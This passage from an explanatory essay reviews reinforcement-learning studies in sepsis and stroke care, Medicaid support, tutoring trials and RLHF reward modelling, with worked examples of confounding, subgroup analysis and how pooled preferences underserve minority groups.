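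Raghu and colleagues examined the policy separately by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. Among patients with scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's. Above 15, the policy differed from the doctors, and patients whose doses matched it did not have the best outcomes. The researchers thought this was probably because they had very few records of such patients, and cautioned against relying on the policy for them. They also warned that their off-policy estimates of the policy's value might be unreliable.

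The result for the middle group is not strong evidence that the policy works there either. Doctors may have given unusual doses to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show, and those patients would have died more often whatever the policy recommended.

### How severity makes treatment look harmful

This last problem is confounding, where something affects both who gets a treatment and how they fare, so a simple comparison mixes its effect with the treatment's. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how confounding biases a learned policy towards too little treatment. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often. If the policy's state does not distinguish them from healthier patients, who get less treatment and usually survive, less treatment looks better for everyone.

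For example, suppose 800 mild and 200 severe patients share one state. Mild patients have a 95% survival rate with or without intensive treatment, but the treatment raises survival among severe patients from 40% to 60%. Doctors can tell the two groups apart, and give intensive treatment to 10% of the mild patients and 90% of the severe ones. The records then look like this.

| Patients | Survived with standard treatment | Survived with intensive treatment |
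|---|---|---|
| Mild | 684 of 720 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Severe | 8 of 20 (40%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| All | 692 of 740 (93.5%) | 184 of 260 (70.8%) |

A program given only the bottom row will estimate that intensive treatment lowers survival by 23 points, and will stop giving it. Survival among severe patients then falls from 58% under the doctors to 40%. That is 36 more deaths per 1,000 patients in this hospital, and it would be 90 per 1,000 in a hospital where half the patients are severe.

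Withholding help gave the best average in the earlier tutoring examples with hidden subgroups, but it doesn't here. Giving everyone intensive treatment would save 40 more people per 1,000 than giving it to nobody, so the policy is wrong even by its own objective.

Liu and colleagues grouped patients' conditions from 21,189 intensive-care stays into 200 states. Ordinary clustering treats all measurements as equally important, so it can put two patients in the same state because they match on many measurements that hardly matter. To avoid this, the researchers first used canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted combinations of measurements most closely related to the treatment given, the clinical diagnosis and survival, then clustered patients on the top five. They also included treatment over the previous 12 hours, since a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of a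 drug is not in the same condition as one who needs no drug.

With this method, patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, shared states with other patients less often. When they did share a state, the two groups had received much more similar doses of vasopressors. This is encouraging, but some improvement was to be expected, because the method had used the diagnoses and doses to choose the combinations.

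Partly separating the subgroups may also not be enough. In the example above, suppose a new state contains 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Survival in that state would still appear to be 84% with standard treatment and 62% with intensive treatment, because most patients who received standard treatment there would be mild cases.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their states remained mixed. Even with the improved states, they found no significant difference in estimated value between the doctors' policy and one that gave every patient no vasopressors and the smallest amount of fluid. Doctors' decisions about these treatments are very unlikely to have made no difference, so some confounding probably remained. The comparison may also undervalue the doctors, since it models them as choosing at random among the treatments recorded for each state, while real doctors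 may know more about the patient than the state contains.

### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

The reward can also reflect how ill patients were at the start. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals since 2018 to study the choice of drugs for preventing further strokes. The learned policies chose among six options, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 to 6, and each point changed the reward by 0.167.

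Importance weighting could not usefully evaluate a policy trained on the standard reward, because the effective sample size was only 94. Fitted Q-evaluation put that policy slightly ahead of the doctors. When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the lead was 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. This is only 6% of a point on the disability scale, but readers could easily mistake it for a real improvement because the p-value is so low.

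Rhee then used a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival, and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. A patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 has done better than expected, while one predicted to score 1 who ends at 1 has done only as well as expected, despite being less disabled. After Rhee similarly adjusted the penalty for early deterioration, the policy's lead was 0.0025 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.007). Its lead in disability after one year fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

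A real advantage should have remained after this adjustment. The predictions depend only on facts fixed before treatment, so subtracting them changes the average for both policies by the same amount. The fall suggests that the apparent advantage came from differences in initial severity rather than from the policy. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed at most 27% of a real benefit, too little to explain the fall.

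The original result had also passed a common sensitivity test, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to fully account for the result. The test could not detect this problem because severity was recorded. Scoring the policy by the network's own estimates would have been worse, since they were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

The study provides weaker evidence about subgroups. With a simpler method, the estimated effect of statins was 4.6 times as large in severe strokes as in mild ones. But 90% of patients received statins, and only 22% had an estimated chance of receiving one between 10% and 90%. The reinforcement learning results showed a similar pattern by severity, but it disappeared when the outcome was a further stroke instead of disability. Rhee treats the difference by severity as a hypothesis to test in a trial.

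A policy trained on patients from before 2018 agreed with doctors' choices for 65.4% of later patients. Rhee interprets this as distribution shift, but national guidelines changed in 2018, so doctors may have changed their choices even if the patients were the same. The 65.4% is also not clearly low, because policies trained on all years together agreed with doctors 61.5% or 72.0% of the time, depending on how the study divided treatment into steps.

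### Medicaid patients and the size of subgroups

Two studies of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, report results by subgroup. Both come from Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients. In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose the next form of support, such as help with housing, mental health or a chronic condition, using the records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. They used SARSA, which updates the value of each action using the action that care teams actually took next, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.

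In a test set of 318 people, a model of patients' responses predicted that 46% would need emergency or hospital care under the policy, compared with 58% under existing practice. The 12-point difference has a 95% interval from 2.2 to 21.8 points. Basu and colleagues also divided people into thirds by their risk before the intervention. The figures below show events prevented, calculated from the published numbers needed to treat.

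| Risk group | Events prevented per 100 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 7 to 32 |
| Medium | 11 | 3 to 21 |
| Low | 4 | below 0 to 9 |

On these figures, the policy helps the people at highest risk most, the opposite of the pattern in the simulated classroom. But this prediction depends on support for substance use, which the policy recommended in 26% of cases and care teams had chosen in fewer than 0.1%. The policy recommended mental health support in 4% of cases, compared with 34% in practice. Substance-use support may well be underused, since 20% of these people had a substance use disorder, but so few received it that the model's forecast of its effect is mostly extrapolation.

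A doubly robust estimate gave a similar reduction of 11.2 points, which Basu and colleagues take as a sign that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to matter much. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because both estimates use the same records and would miss the same unrecorded differences between patients. Basu and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

They also report that the gap between racial and ethnic groups, measured by differences in error rates, fell from 8.9% to 5.6%, a reduction of 3.3 points (interval 1.1 to 5.5). If the test set had the same composition as the whole sample, it included about 16 Hispanic and three Asian patients. One more event among 16 people would change their event rate by about 6 points, so figures for the smallest groups could easily change in another sample.

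In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to build fairness into training. Their method, FG-FARL, estimates the risk of an adverse event in each recorded situation and sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Situations below the group's threshold count as safe, and the method trains the policy to copy care teams' choices only in those situations.

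Each group's risk threshold can be set to equalise either coverage or harm. In coverage mode, about 90% of each group's situations count as safe. If the riskiest tenth of situations starts at a 5% risk in one group and 15% in another, those become the thresholds, and situations with three times the risk can count as safe in the second group. In harm mode, each group gets the highest threshold that keeps its rate of adverse events below a shared limit. In either mode, a group with fewer than 200 cases gets the common threshold because its own would be too unstable.

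The method did equalise coverage across racial groups, at 87.5% to 88.1%. The policy's estimated values are below. Values closer to zero mean fewer adverse events.

| Group | People's records evaluated | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |
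| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |

The "Other" group has a worse value than the Black and White groups, and its interval does not overlap with theirs. The interval for Hispanic patients is more than three times as wide as the one for White patients. A second policy, which simply copied care teams while giving the groups equal weight, had the same values as the first to three decimal places in every group, so the thresholds equalised which situations counted as safe without measurably changing any group's estimated outcome.

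Basu and colleagues attribute the near-identical values partly to rare adverse events and an evaluation model with few inputs. A typical difference in age, time or previous reward also changed the policy's relative odds of choosing any two actions by less than 1%, so the policy could hardly adapt to individuals or to a subgroup with different needs.

### One million students and the same hint for everyone

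Randomised records avoid confounding because people receive actions at random. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from six online science courses. When a student answered a question wrongly, the system chose at random among the available responses, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or no help. The student then tried again.

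The researchers used these records to choose one response per question for all students, and compared the resulting policy with random choice in 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, the share of correct second attempts rose from 58.5% to 68.3%, and the share of sessions in which students reached ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%.

They then tested whether choosing the response to suit each student, based on ability, response time and other recorded characteristics, would improve results further. Among about 7,500 actions, personalising significantly improved on the single best response for only three when the outcome was the second attempt, and for one when it was later ability. It never significantly improved the share of successful sessions or the combined reward.

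A change in the mix of students can change the best single response only if that response works better than the alternatives for some students and worse for others. Suppose a hint raises success by 10 points for weaker students and 2 points for stronger ones, compared with the best alternative. Everyone should get the hint, whatever the mix, even though weaker students benefit more. If the hint instead lowers success by 2 points for stronger students, it is the better choice for the class only when weaker students make up more than a sixth of it. Schmucker and colleagues found few signs of such opposite effects, so a change in the mix of students would probably matter little for most of these choices.

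Tutoring in the simulated classroom took up strong students' time and lowered their reward, but hints in the science courses carry no such penalty. The policy in those courses also acts only after a wrong answer, so a weaker class would make more mistakes and get more help without any change to the policy.

The study is less conclusive about questions that few students answered. It required at least 100 students per action. If each action had exactly 100, half of them weaker and half stronger, and about 60% succeeded, the estimated difference in benefit between the two halves would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a real difference of 20 points could easily go unnoticed. With 900 students per action, the standard error would be about 5 points.

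Schmucker and colleagues also note that most of the questions test recall, and that students might differ more on questions requiring deeper understanding. Their analysis left out sessions in which students answered fewer than five different questions, so it provides little evidence about students who gave up quickly.

### When the next group is different

Programmes that run repeatedly can learn from each group of participants before serving the next. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Its first deployment served sedentary adults in the American Midwest. The second and third served adults with moderately high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth served adults with obesity in the Southwest.

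The first deployment sent suggestions at random. The second used data from the first to set its starting estimates and to predict how a suggestion would affect later activity, then continued to learn about each participant separately. Gazi and colleagues explain that reusing the data probably introduced some bias, because the new participants differed from the old ones, but each person supplied too little data for the app to learn everything from scratch.

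Pooling data from many people makes early decisions less erratic but biases them towards what suits the average person. Suppose an app's suggestions added an average of 100 steps each for earlier participants, but a new participant walks 50 fewer steps after each one. If the app gives 20% of the weight to the new person's data, it still estimates that a suggestion will add 70 steps. It will keep sending suggestions until that weight exceeds two-thirds, and the person may delete the app before then.

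Gazi and colleagues find "little systematic understanding" of how such methods perform when the population or its responses change between deployments. This is true both of choosing an algorithm from earlier data and of starting a new algorithm with what an earlier one learned. Many of the simulators researchers use to choose an algorithm assume that responses stay the same over time, so they are a poor test of how it will handle these changes.

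A programme can at least collect data useful for the next population. The second and third deployments of HeartSteps kept some randomness in every decision, even when one action looked better. This probably lowered the immediate benefit to participants, but it kept the importance weights small. If every action has at least a 20% chance, no single decision can have a weight above 5. In the hospital example at the start of this section, the same minimum would have given standard treatment to about 20 of the 100 severe patients instead of five. Doctors could justify this only if they were unsure which treatment was better.

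## Trials with students

Randomised trials avoid the confounding that can bias estimates from ordinary records. In two trials of learned tutoring policies, the students who started with the least knowledge gained the most. These results do not necessarily contradict the classroom simulation, in which a learned tutor failed more than half of the weakest students in a harder class. The simulation compared a learned tutor with a rule that responds to need, after the class had changed, and neither trial made that comparison.

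### A Python course in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 1,047 students from ten Taipei high schools in a five-month Python programming course. All students had the same course material and chatbot tutor, which offered guidance without giving away answers. Only the order of the practice problems differed. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard in each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem.

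Two of the researchers describe the method in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* interview. Each module had a bank of about 40 problems. The system inferred what a student understood from code submissions, attempted solutions and conversations with the chatbot. It then kept the student at the same difficulty or moved them up. According to AEI, a US think tank, language models extracted the signals from the students' behaviour.

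The algorithm treats tutoring as a partially observable Markov decision process. The program can't directly observe the state, which is what the student knows, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates them as evidence comes in. Suppose students who are ready for medium problems solve an easy one at the first attempt 80% of the time, and other students 40% of the time. If the program starts with a 30% probability that a student is ready, one success raises it to 46%, a second to 63% and a third to 77%. A program that moves students up at 75% would do so after the third success. A full solution also considers how each problem affects later decisions, since a problem that is poor practice may still reveal a lot about what the student knows.

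The main results cover about 770 students, who took the final exam in person without digital devices. Those given the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The researchers also equate it to six to nine months of extra schooling, which is hard to take literally for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

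Students with the personalised sequence also practised for roughly an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other students. The researchers think these students did better because they were more engaged. The trial can't separate the benefit of well-matched problems from the benefit of more practice, although the sequence presumably caused the extra practice too.

### Comparing gains between subgroups

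Students who were new to Python gained 0.215 standard deviations from the personalised sequence, while those with experience gained 0.008. The gain was 0.173 in lower-tier schools and 0.039 in higher-tier ones. These differences may not mean that the algorithm helped only the students who needed it most.

A gain that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the effect differs between the groups. Andrew Gelman explains why in the blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is clearly significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which could easily be chance.

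The right way to test whether one group gained more than another is to estimate the difference between their gains directly. For Python experience, Chung and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.249 standard deviations in favour of beginners, slightly more than the gap between the two separate estimates. The p-value was 0.066, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.51. For school tier, the difference was 0.145 with a p-value of 0.328, which implies an interval from about −0.15 to 0.44. The trial therefore provides some evidence that beginners gained more, but very little that students at lower-tier schools did.

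Most trials are too small to show whether effects differ between subgroups. If the students are divided into two equal subgroups, the difference between the subgroups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore requires four times as many students. The Taipei trial was just large enough to detect an overall gain of 0.15, so it had little chance of detecting a difference of that size between subgroups.

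The figure for beginners better supports a simpler claim, that the algorithm did not leave them behind as a group. But beginners are a broad category, and a few who struggled badly could do worse with the algorithm while the average beginner did better. All the students had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen a university application, and many were highly motivated and had well-educated parents. The results also leave out about a quarter of the students who enrolled, and those who stop attending a course are often the ones who find it hardest.

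### Why the Taipei system resembles a rule

The Taipei system kept revising its estimate of each student, but accurate estimates help only if the policy responds to them in the right way, so they are not enough to explain why beginners did well. The simulated tutor also estimated each student's mastery, and the network trained on typical students still withheld tutoring from many weak ones.

The two systems could also take different actions. In the simulation, a bad decision could leave a weak student without tutoring, whereas in Taipei a student who was not ready to move on got another problem at the same level. Students who needed more practice therefore got more, much as they would under a mastery threshold. In this respect, the Taipei system is closer to a responsive rule than to a network that can learn to withhold help.

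It could still rely on estimates from an earlier population. Suppose the program in the example above had mostly served stronger classes and started with a 70% probability that a student is ready. Solving one problem would raise the probability to 82%, and the program would move the student up. Among students who aren't ready, 40% would solve the first problem and move up, whereas only 6% would solve three in a row. If students can only stay at a level or move up, as the researchers describe it, the program can't return a student who moved up too early to easier problems.

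The fixed sequence was also a weak comparison, because it moved everyone up on the same schedule whether or not they were ready. A college could instead use a simple rule, such as moving students up after three correct answers in a row. The trial didn't test such a rule, so it's unknown whether one would have matched the gain of 0.15. The trial therefore shows that responding to students helped, but not that reinforcement learning was necessary. Both groups also came from the same schools, so the trial can't show how the algorithm would perform in a different population.

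### A policy moved to another group of students

Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, moved a policy to a different population. They built a story-based maths activity in which an AI guide decided how to support each student. Their first study, in which the guide learned its policy, analysed groups of 258 and 68 students. They then distilled the policy, training a simpler model to imitate it, and used that model with students from a lower-income population. This second study had groups of only 17 and 18.

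The guide had no significant effect on average scores. But among students who scored 0 to 2 out of 8 on the first test, those with the guide gained more than two points on average in both studies. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a policy learned in one population can sometimes benefit another, and call their view cautious optimism.

The gain of two points needs a comparison, because students with very low scores tend to do better the second time even if they learn nothing. Some of them were simply unlucky on the first test. Suppose the class averages 4 points on both tests and the correlation between the two scores is 0.6. Students who scored 1 on the first test would then average

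4 + 0.6 × (1 − 4) = 2.2

on the second, a gain of 1.2 points without any learning. The evidence for the guide is therefore the extra gain over low scorers in the control group, and not the doubling of their scores.

One such comparison was significant, but not after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because testing four independent subgroups at the usual 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. The control group also had no adaptive help, so even a real advantage might come from having any guide that responds to students, and a hand-written one could have done as well.

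The second study was too small to show whether the guide was less effective with the new students. With groups of 17 and 18, the standard error of the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If the guide had improved scores by half a standard deviation, a large effect in education, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result. It would have been no better at detecting harm of the same size. The study also didn't test a policy trained on lower-income students, so it can't show how much better a locally trained guide would have been. The similar gains of the lowest scorers are encouraging, but they come from a handful of students in the second study.

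### A rule and a learned policy in the same course

One trial did compare a hand-written rule with a learned policy. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 113 university students practised logic proofs with software that gave them three types of task: solving a problem on their own, completing the missing steps of a guided example, and finding and fixing the errors in a faulty one.

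For one group, the software chose the type of task at random. For a second group, it used a formula that compared the student's estimated mastery of each logical rule with the average for 721 earlier students. When the formula assigned an example, students who were behind got a guided one and students who were ahead got a faulty one. These cut-offs stay fixed when a new class arrives. For the third group, the software used a deep Q-network trained on the records of 103 students from one semester.

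Both adaptive methods raised the average final test score from 65.7 to about 72. Tithi and colleagues then split students by their scores on the first test.

| Students | Random choice | Rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half on the first test | 60.4 | 69.8 | 65.1 |
| Upper half on the first test | 71.2 | 75.3 | 77.9 |

As in the simulated classroom, the rule did best for weaker students and the learned policy did best for stronger ones, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. The rule's advantage over random choice was 5.3 points larger in the lower half than in the upper half, with a standard error of 3.9, so the difference is not significant. The learned policy's advantage also did not differ significantly between the halves.

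The direct comparison in the lower half is also uncertain. The rule's lead of 4.7 points over the learned policy is based on 15 students in one group and 22 in the other. The standard error of that lead would be about 3 points even if each student's six test scores were independent, and they are not, because a student who does badly on one problem tends to do badly on the next. The published analysis allows for differences between problems but apparently not between students, so its standard errors are probably too small. It also includes only students who finished all seven levels, so it may miss those who struggled most.

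The learned policy assigned guided examples 60% of the time and faulty ones only 4% of the time. Tithi and colleagues suggest that it preferred guided examples because they take less time, which the reward favored. The reward was the test score multiplied by one minus the time spent on the current problem, with time on a scale from 0 to 1. A task that leads to a score of 0.80 but takes 0.5 units of time earns 0.40, while one that leads to a score of 0.70 in 0.3 units earns 0.49. The policy's advantage in this trial was if anything larger among stronger students, although research on expertise reversal would predict that so much guidance suits weaker students best.

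More training data would not necessarily have produced a better policy. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) tested a policy learned from a small set of students' own decisions in a probability course. The policy let students choose how to work on each problem and intervened only when their choice differed from its own. After adjustment for earlier scores, these students did better on the final test than students under a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a much larger set of records. They also did better than students who had no adaptive guidance. The two learned policies also differed in method and in how often they overruled students, so the smaller data set alone can't explain the better results.

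### Students who respond differently

Educational researchers call a difference like the one in the logic course an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that the effect of a teaching method depends on something about the student, such as prior knowledge or working memory. *The Impact of Looking Further Ahead* (2021) describes a common form, in which some students do about equally well under any method while others are sensitive to the choice. If the weaker students are the sensitive ones, they will gain the most from a better policy and lose the most from a worse one.

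*Off-policy selection* tries to use such differences by choosing among existing policies using past records. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) tests a method that chooses a policy separately for each subgroup of students. Two of the subgroups had learned almost nothing in earlier semesters. One group rushed through questions without seriously attempting any of them, and the other overused hints and still made more mistakes.

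The two weaker subgroups both improved under the policies chosen for them. Their normalised learning gain, which adjusts a student's improvement for how much room there was to improve, averaged 24.0 in the first subgroup (95% interval 10.2 to 37.7) and 31.7 in the second (10.1 to 53.3). Similar students in earlier semesters averaged slightly below zero. The two stronger subgroups gained 17.7 and 13.6 points, but both intervals included zero.

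Each student's subgroup determined which policy they got, and their results were compared with those of students from previous semesters, so assignment was not random. A new lecturer or an easier test could have produced part of the improvement. The two weak subgroups also had only 12 and 6 students in the new semester. If one of the six had gained 60 points less, that subgroup's average gain would have been 10 points lower. Like the result for the lowest scorers in the maths activity, this one is promising but based on very few students.

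The behaviour of these students also shows a limit of simple rules. A rule that offers a hint after every mistake would usually give weaker students more help, but it would give students who already click through hints without thinking more hints that don't help them. A policy that detected this pattern could do better, whether people wrote it or an algorithm learned it.

### Adaptive help without reinforcement learning

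A trial in India suggests that matching exercises to students' levels can be enough to help the weakest students. De Barros and Ganimian (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?*, studied 1,528 students in grades 6 to 8 who used the same mathematics software. The control group could see only exercises for their own grade. The other group took a diagnostic test, started at the level it indicated and moved up as they improved. The two groups' exercises often differed greatly in level, because the average sixth-grader was working at a fourth-grade level.

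After nine months, the average gain was 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.13), but students in the lowest quarter of their grade gained 0.22. These figures imply that the other three-quarters of the sample gained nothing on average from matching. The median student had used the software for less than six hours in total.

The headline figure is again uncertain. After correction for multiple tests, the advantage for weaker students remained significant only at the 10% level. When de Barros and Ganimian identified weak students by the software's own diagnostic test instead, it was not significant even at that level. About 29% of students also missed the final test. Still, the advantage has a straightforward explanation, since a student who can't subtract two-digit numbers will get little from algebra exercises. This could also explain the results in Taipei, where the fixed sequence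 moved beginners on to harder problems whether they were ready or not.

The effect of a tutoring program also depends on what it replaces. De Barros and Ganimian cite earlier research on a program that helped students in Indian schools for disadvantaged children but had negative effects in a well-run network of schools in the same state. Students in the well-run schools might have responded to the software in the same way as the others, but for them it replaced better teaching.

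### Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone

A recent trial found the opposite pattern to Taipei, with larger gains for students who started with stronger mathematical skills. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in 12 schools in Sierra Leone used the company's chatbot tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students in these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). The effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation of initial mathematical skill (p = 0.002). By these estimates, a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations, and a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45.

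The subgroup difference in Sierra Leone is clearly significant, unlike those in Taipei. But the control classes had standard teaching without the chatbot, so the trial did not compare a learned policy with a rule. In Taipei, both groups had a chatbot, and the algorithm decided what students should practise. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote opening prompts, and pairs of students then worked with the chatbot on a shared device. Chung argues in the interview with the Mack Institute that students who don't know what to ask will not benefit from a chatbot. This may partly explain why the weaker students gained less, although the trial did not test it.

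### Decades of tutoring experiments

By the end of 2018, about 40 controlled experiments had compared tutoring policies based on reinforcement learning, or on similar methods, with other ways of choosing what students do next. In 21 of them, at least one learned policy significantly outperformed every alternative. Ten showed no significant difference, and in four a learned policy beat some alternatives but not others. Another four showed no overall difference but a significant advantage for lower-performing students.

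These last four results are probably not all due to chance. If 14 experiments with no overall effect each tested a single group of weaker students, chance would produce a significant advantage for that group about once in every three sets of 14. But researchers who try several ways of dividing a class would get more false positives, and may be more likely to report the interesting ones. Weaker students also have more room to improve, so any better method can show up more clearly in their scores.

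The favourable record depends heavily on the task and the comparison. Learned policies outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments on tasks such as memorising foreign vocabulary, where psychologists have good models of how people learn and forget. Only 3 of 15 experiments in real classrooms found a significant overall advantage. Most of the favourable experiments also compared the learned policy with a random sequence or another weak alternative. In the one experiment where the alternative did better, it followed a psychological model of memory whose settings researchers had chosen by hand rather than fitted to data.

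One of the experiments that found no difference involved a real change of population, which is rare. Researchers used the records of earlier students to build several models of how children learn fractions, and looked for a policy that did well in all of them. The models predicted that a simple adaptive policy would beat the standard sequence, but with new students there was no detectable difference between the two. The researchers then noticed that these students were quite different from the earlier ones, and that the software had also presented the problems in a different order. Either change could have made the predictions wrong.

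## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

The chatbots in the Taipei and Sierra Leone trials run on language models. Such a model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to make it a better assistant. In this last stage, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the model's answer.

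For most requests, the reward comes from people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, software can instead check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0.

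Either kind of training could leave some users with worse answers than the model is able to give. The text used in pretraining could have the same effect, and a test of a finished assistant can't separate these causes.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

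Suppose 90% of the people asking for help with algebra are experienced and 10% are beginners. Answer A is brief, and answer B works through every step. Experienced users prefer A in 80% of comparisons, and beginners prefer it in 10%. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, the pooled preference for A is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. Trained on beginners' comparisons alone, it would score B higher by about 2.2. More comparisons from the same mix would only make the estimate of 1.0 more precise.

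Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. The usual objective is the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model originally gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, it will now give B about once in 21,000 answers, although raters preferred B in 27% of comparisons.

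With these preferences, a model would favour B only if beginners made up more than 43% of raters. In the earlier tutoring example, helping everyone was worthwhile once 12% of students needed it, because the reward depended on how much each student gained. Comparisons don't record how much is at stake for each rater, so a beginner who can't follow the brief answer counts the same as an experienced user who saves ten seconds by reading it.

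With three answers, a single score for each answer may not represent even the majority. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that the pooled reward model's parameters must differ from those that suit a given group by at least

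ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D limits the size of the model's inputs. When there are only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences, 0.7 in the algebra example. The numerator is then 0.63 for beginners and 0.07 for experienced users. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it matters only where the prompt leaves the group unclear. If a student writes "I'm new to this", the reward model can learn to score B higher for that prompt.

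They also tested the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate raters with two different sets of preferences and varying the ratio between them. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
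| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When majority raters outnumbered minority raters 10:1, the reward model disagreed with the minority more often than it agreed. A developer who tested it on people in the same 10:1 mix would have seen 68.9% agreement, slightly higher than with equal groups. The researchers changed only the mix of raters, so this failure comes from the preference data, not from pretraining.

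### Protecting the minority's preferences

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters, assigning each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices. They then train the assistant to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In the algebra example, if each group's less preferred answer has a reward of 0, an assistant that gives A with probability q gets an average reward of 1.39q from experienced users and 2.20(1 − q) from beginners. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 0.61. This value doesn't depend on the groups' shares, so a population shift would leave the policy unchanged. However, it assumes that the two groups' less preferred answers have equal reward, which comparisons can't confirm because they show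 only differences in reward within a group. Also, 61% of beginners would still get the brief answer. An assistant that first asked whether the student had done algebra before could give nearly everyone the right one.

In all three pairs of groups tested, the max-min method did better for both groups than a single reward model trained on equal groups. It increased how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each of these win rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so the individual improvements could be due to chance.

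Small minorities most need the max-min method, but *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) later showed that it served a minority poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the data, because the group's own reward model then had little data to train on. The paper's alternative learns a common set of features from everyone's comparisons and learns only the weights on those features separately for each group.

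In one task, which resembles tutoring, the simulated majority wanted short solutions to school mathematics problems, while the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. An assistant trained on the true preferences scored an average of 0.41 for the minority.

| Minority's share of data | Max-min method | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
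| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped when the minority was rare, but not once it supplied 15% of the data. In a second task, writing film reviews, sharing features helped at every minority proportion tested, up to 20%. All of these scores came from automatic measures, so they don't show whether real students would have found the questions helpful.

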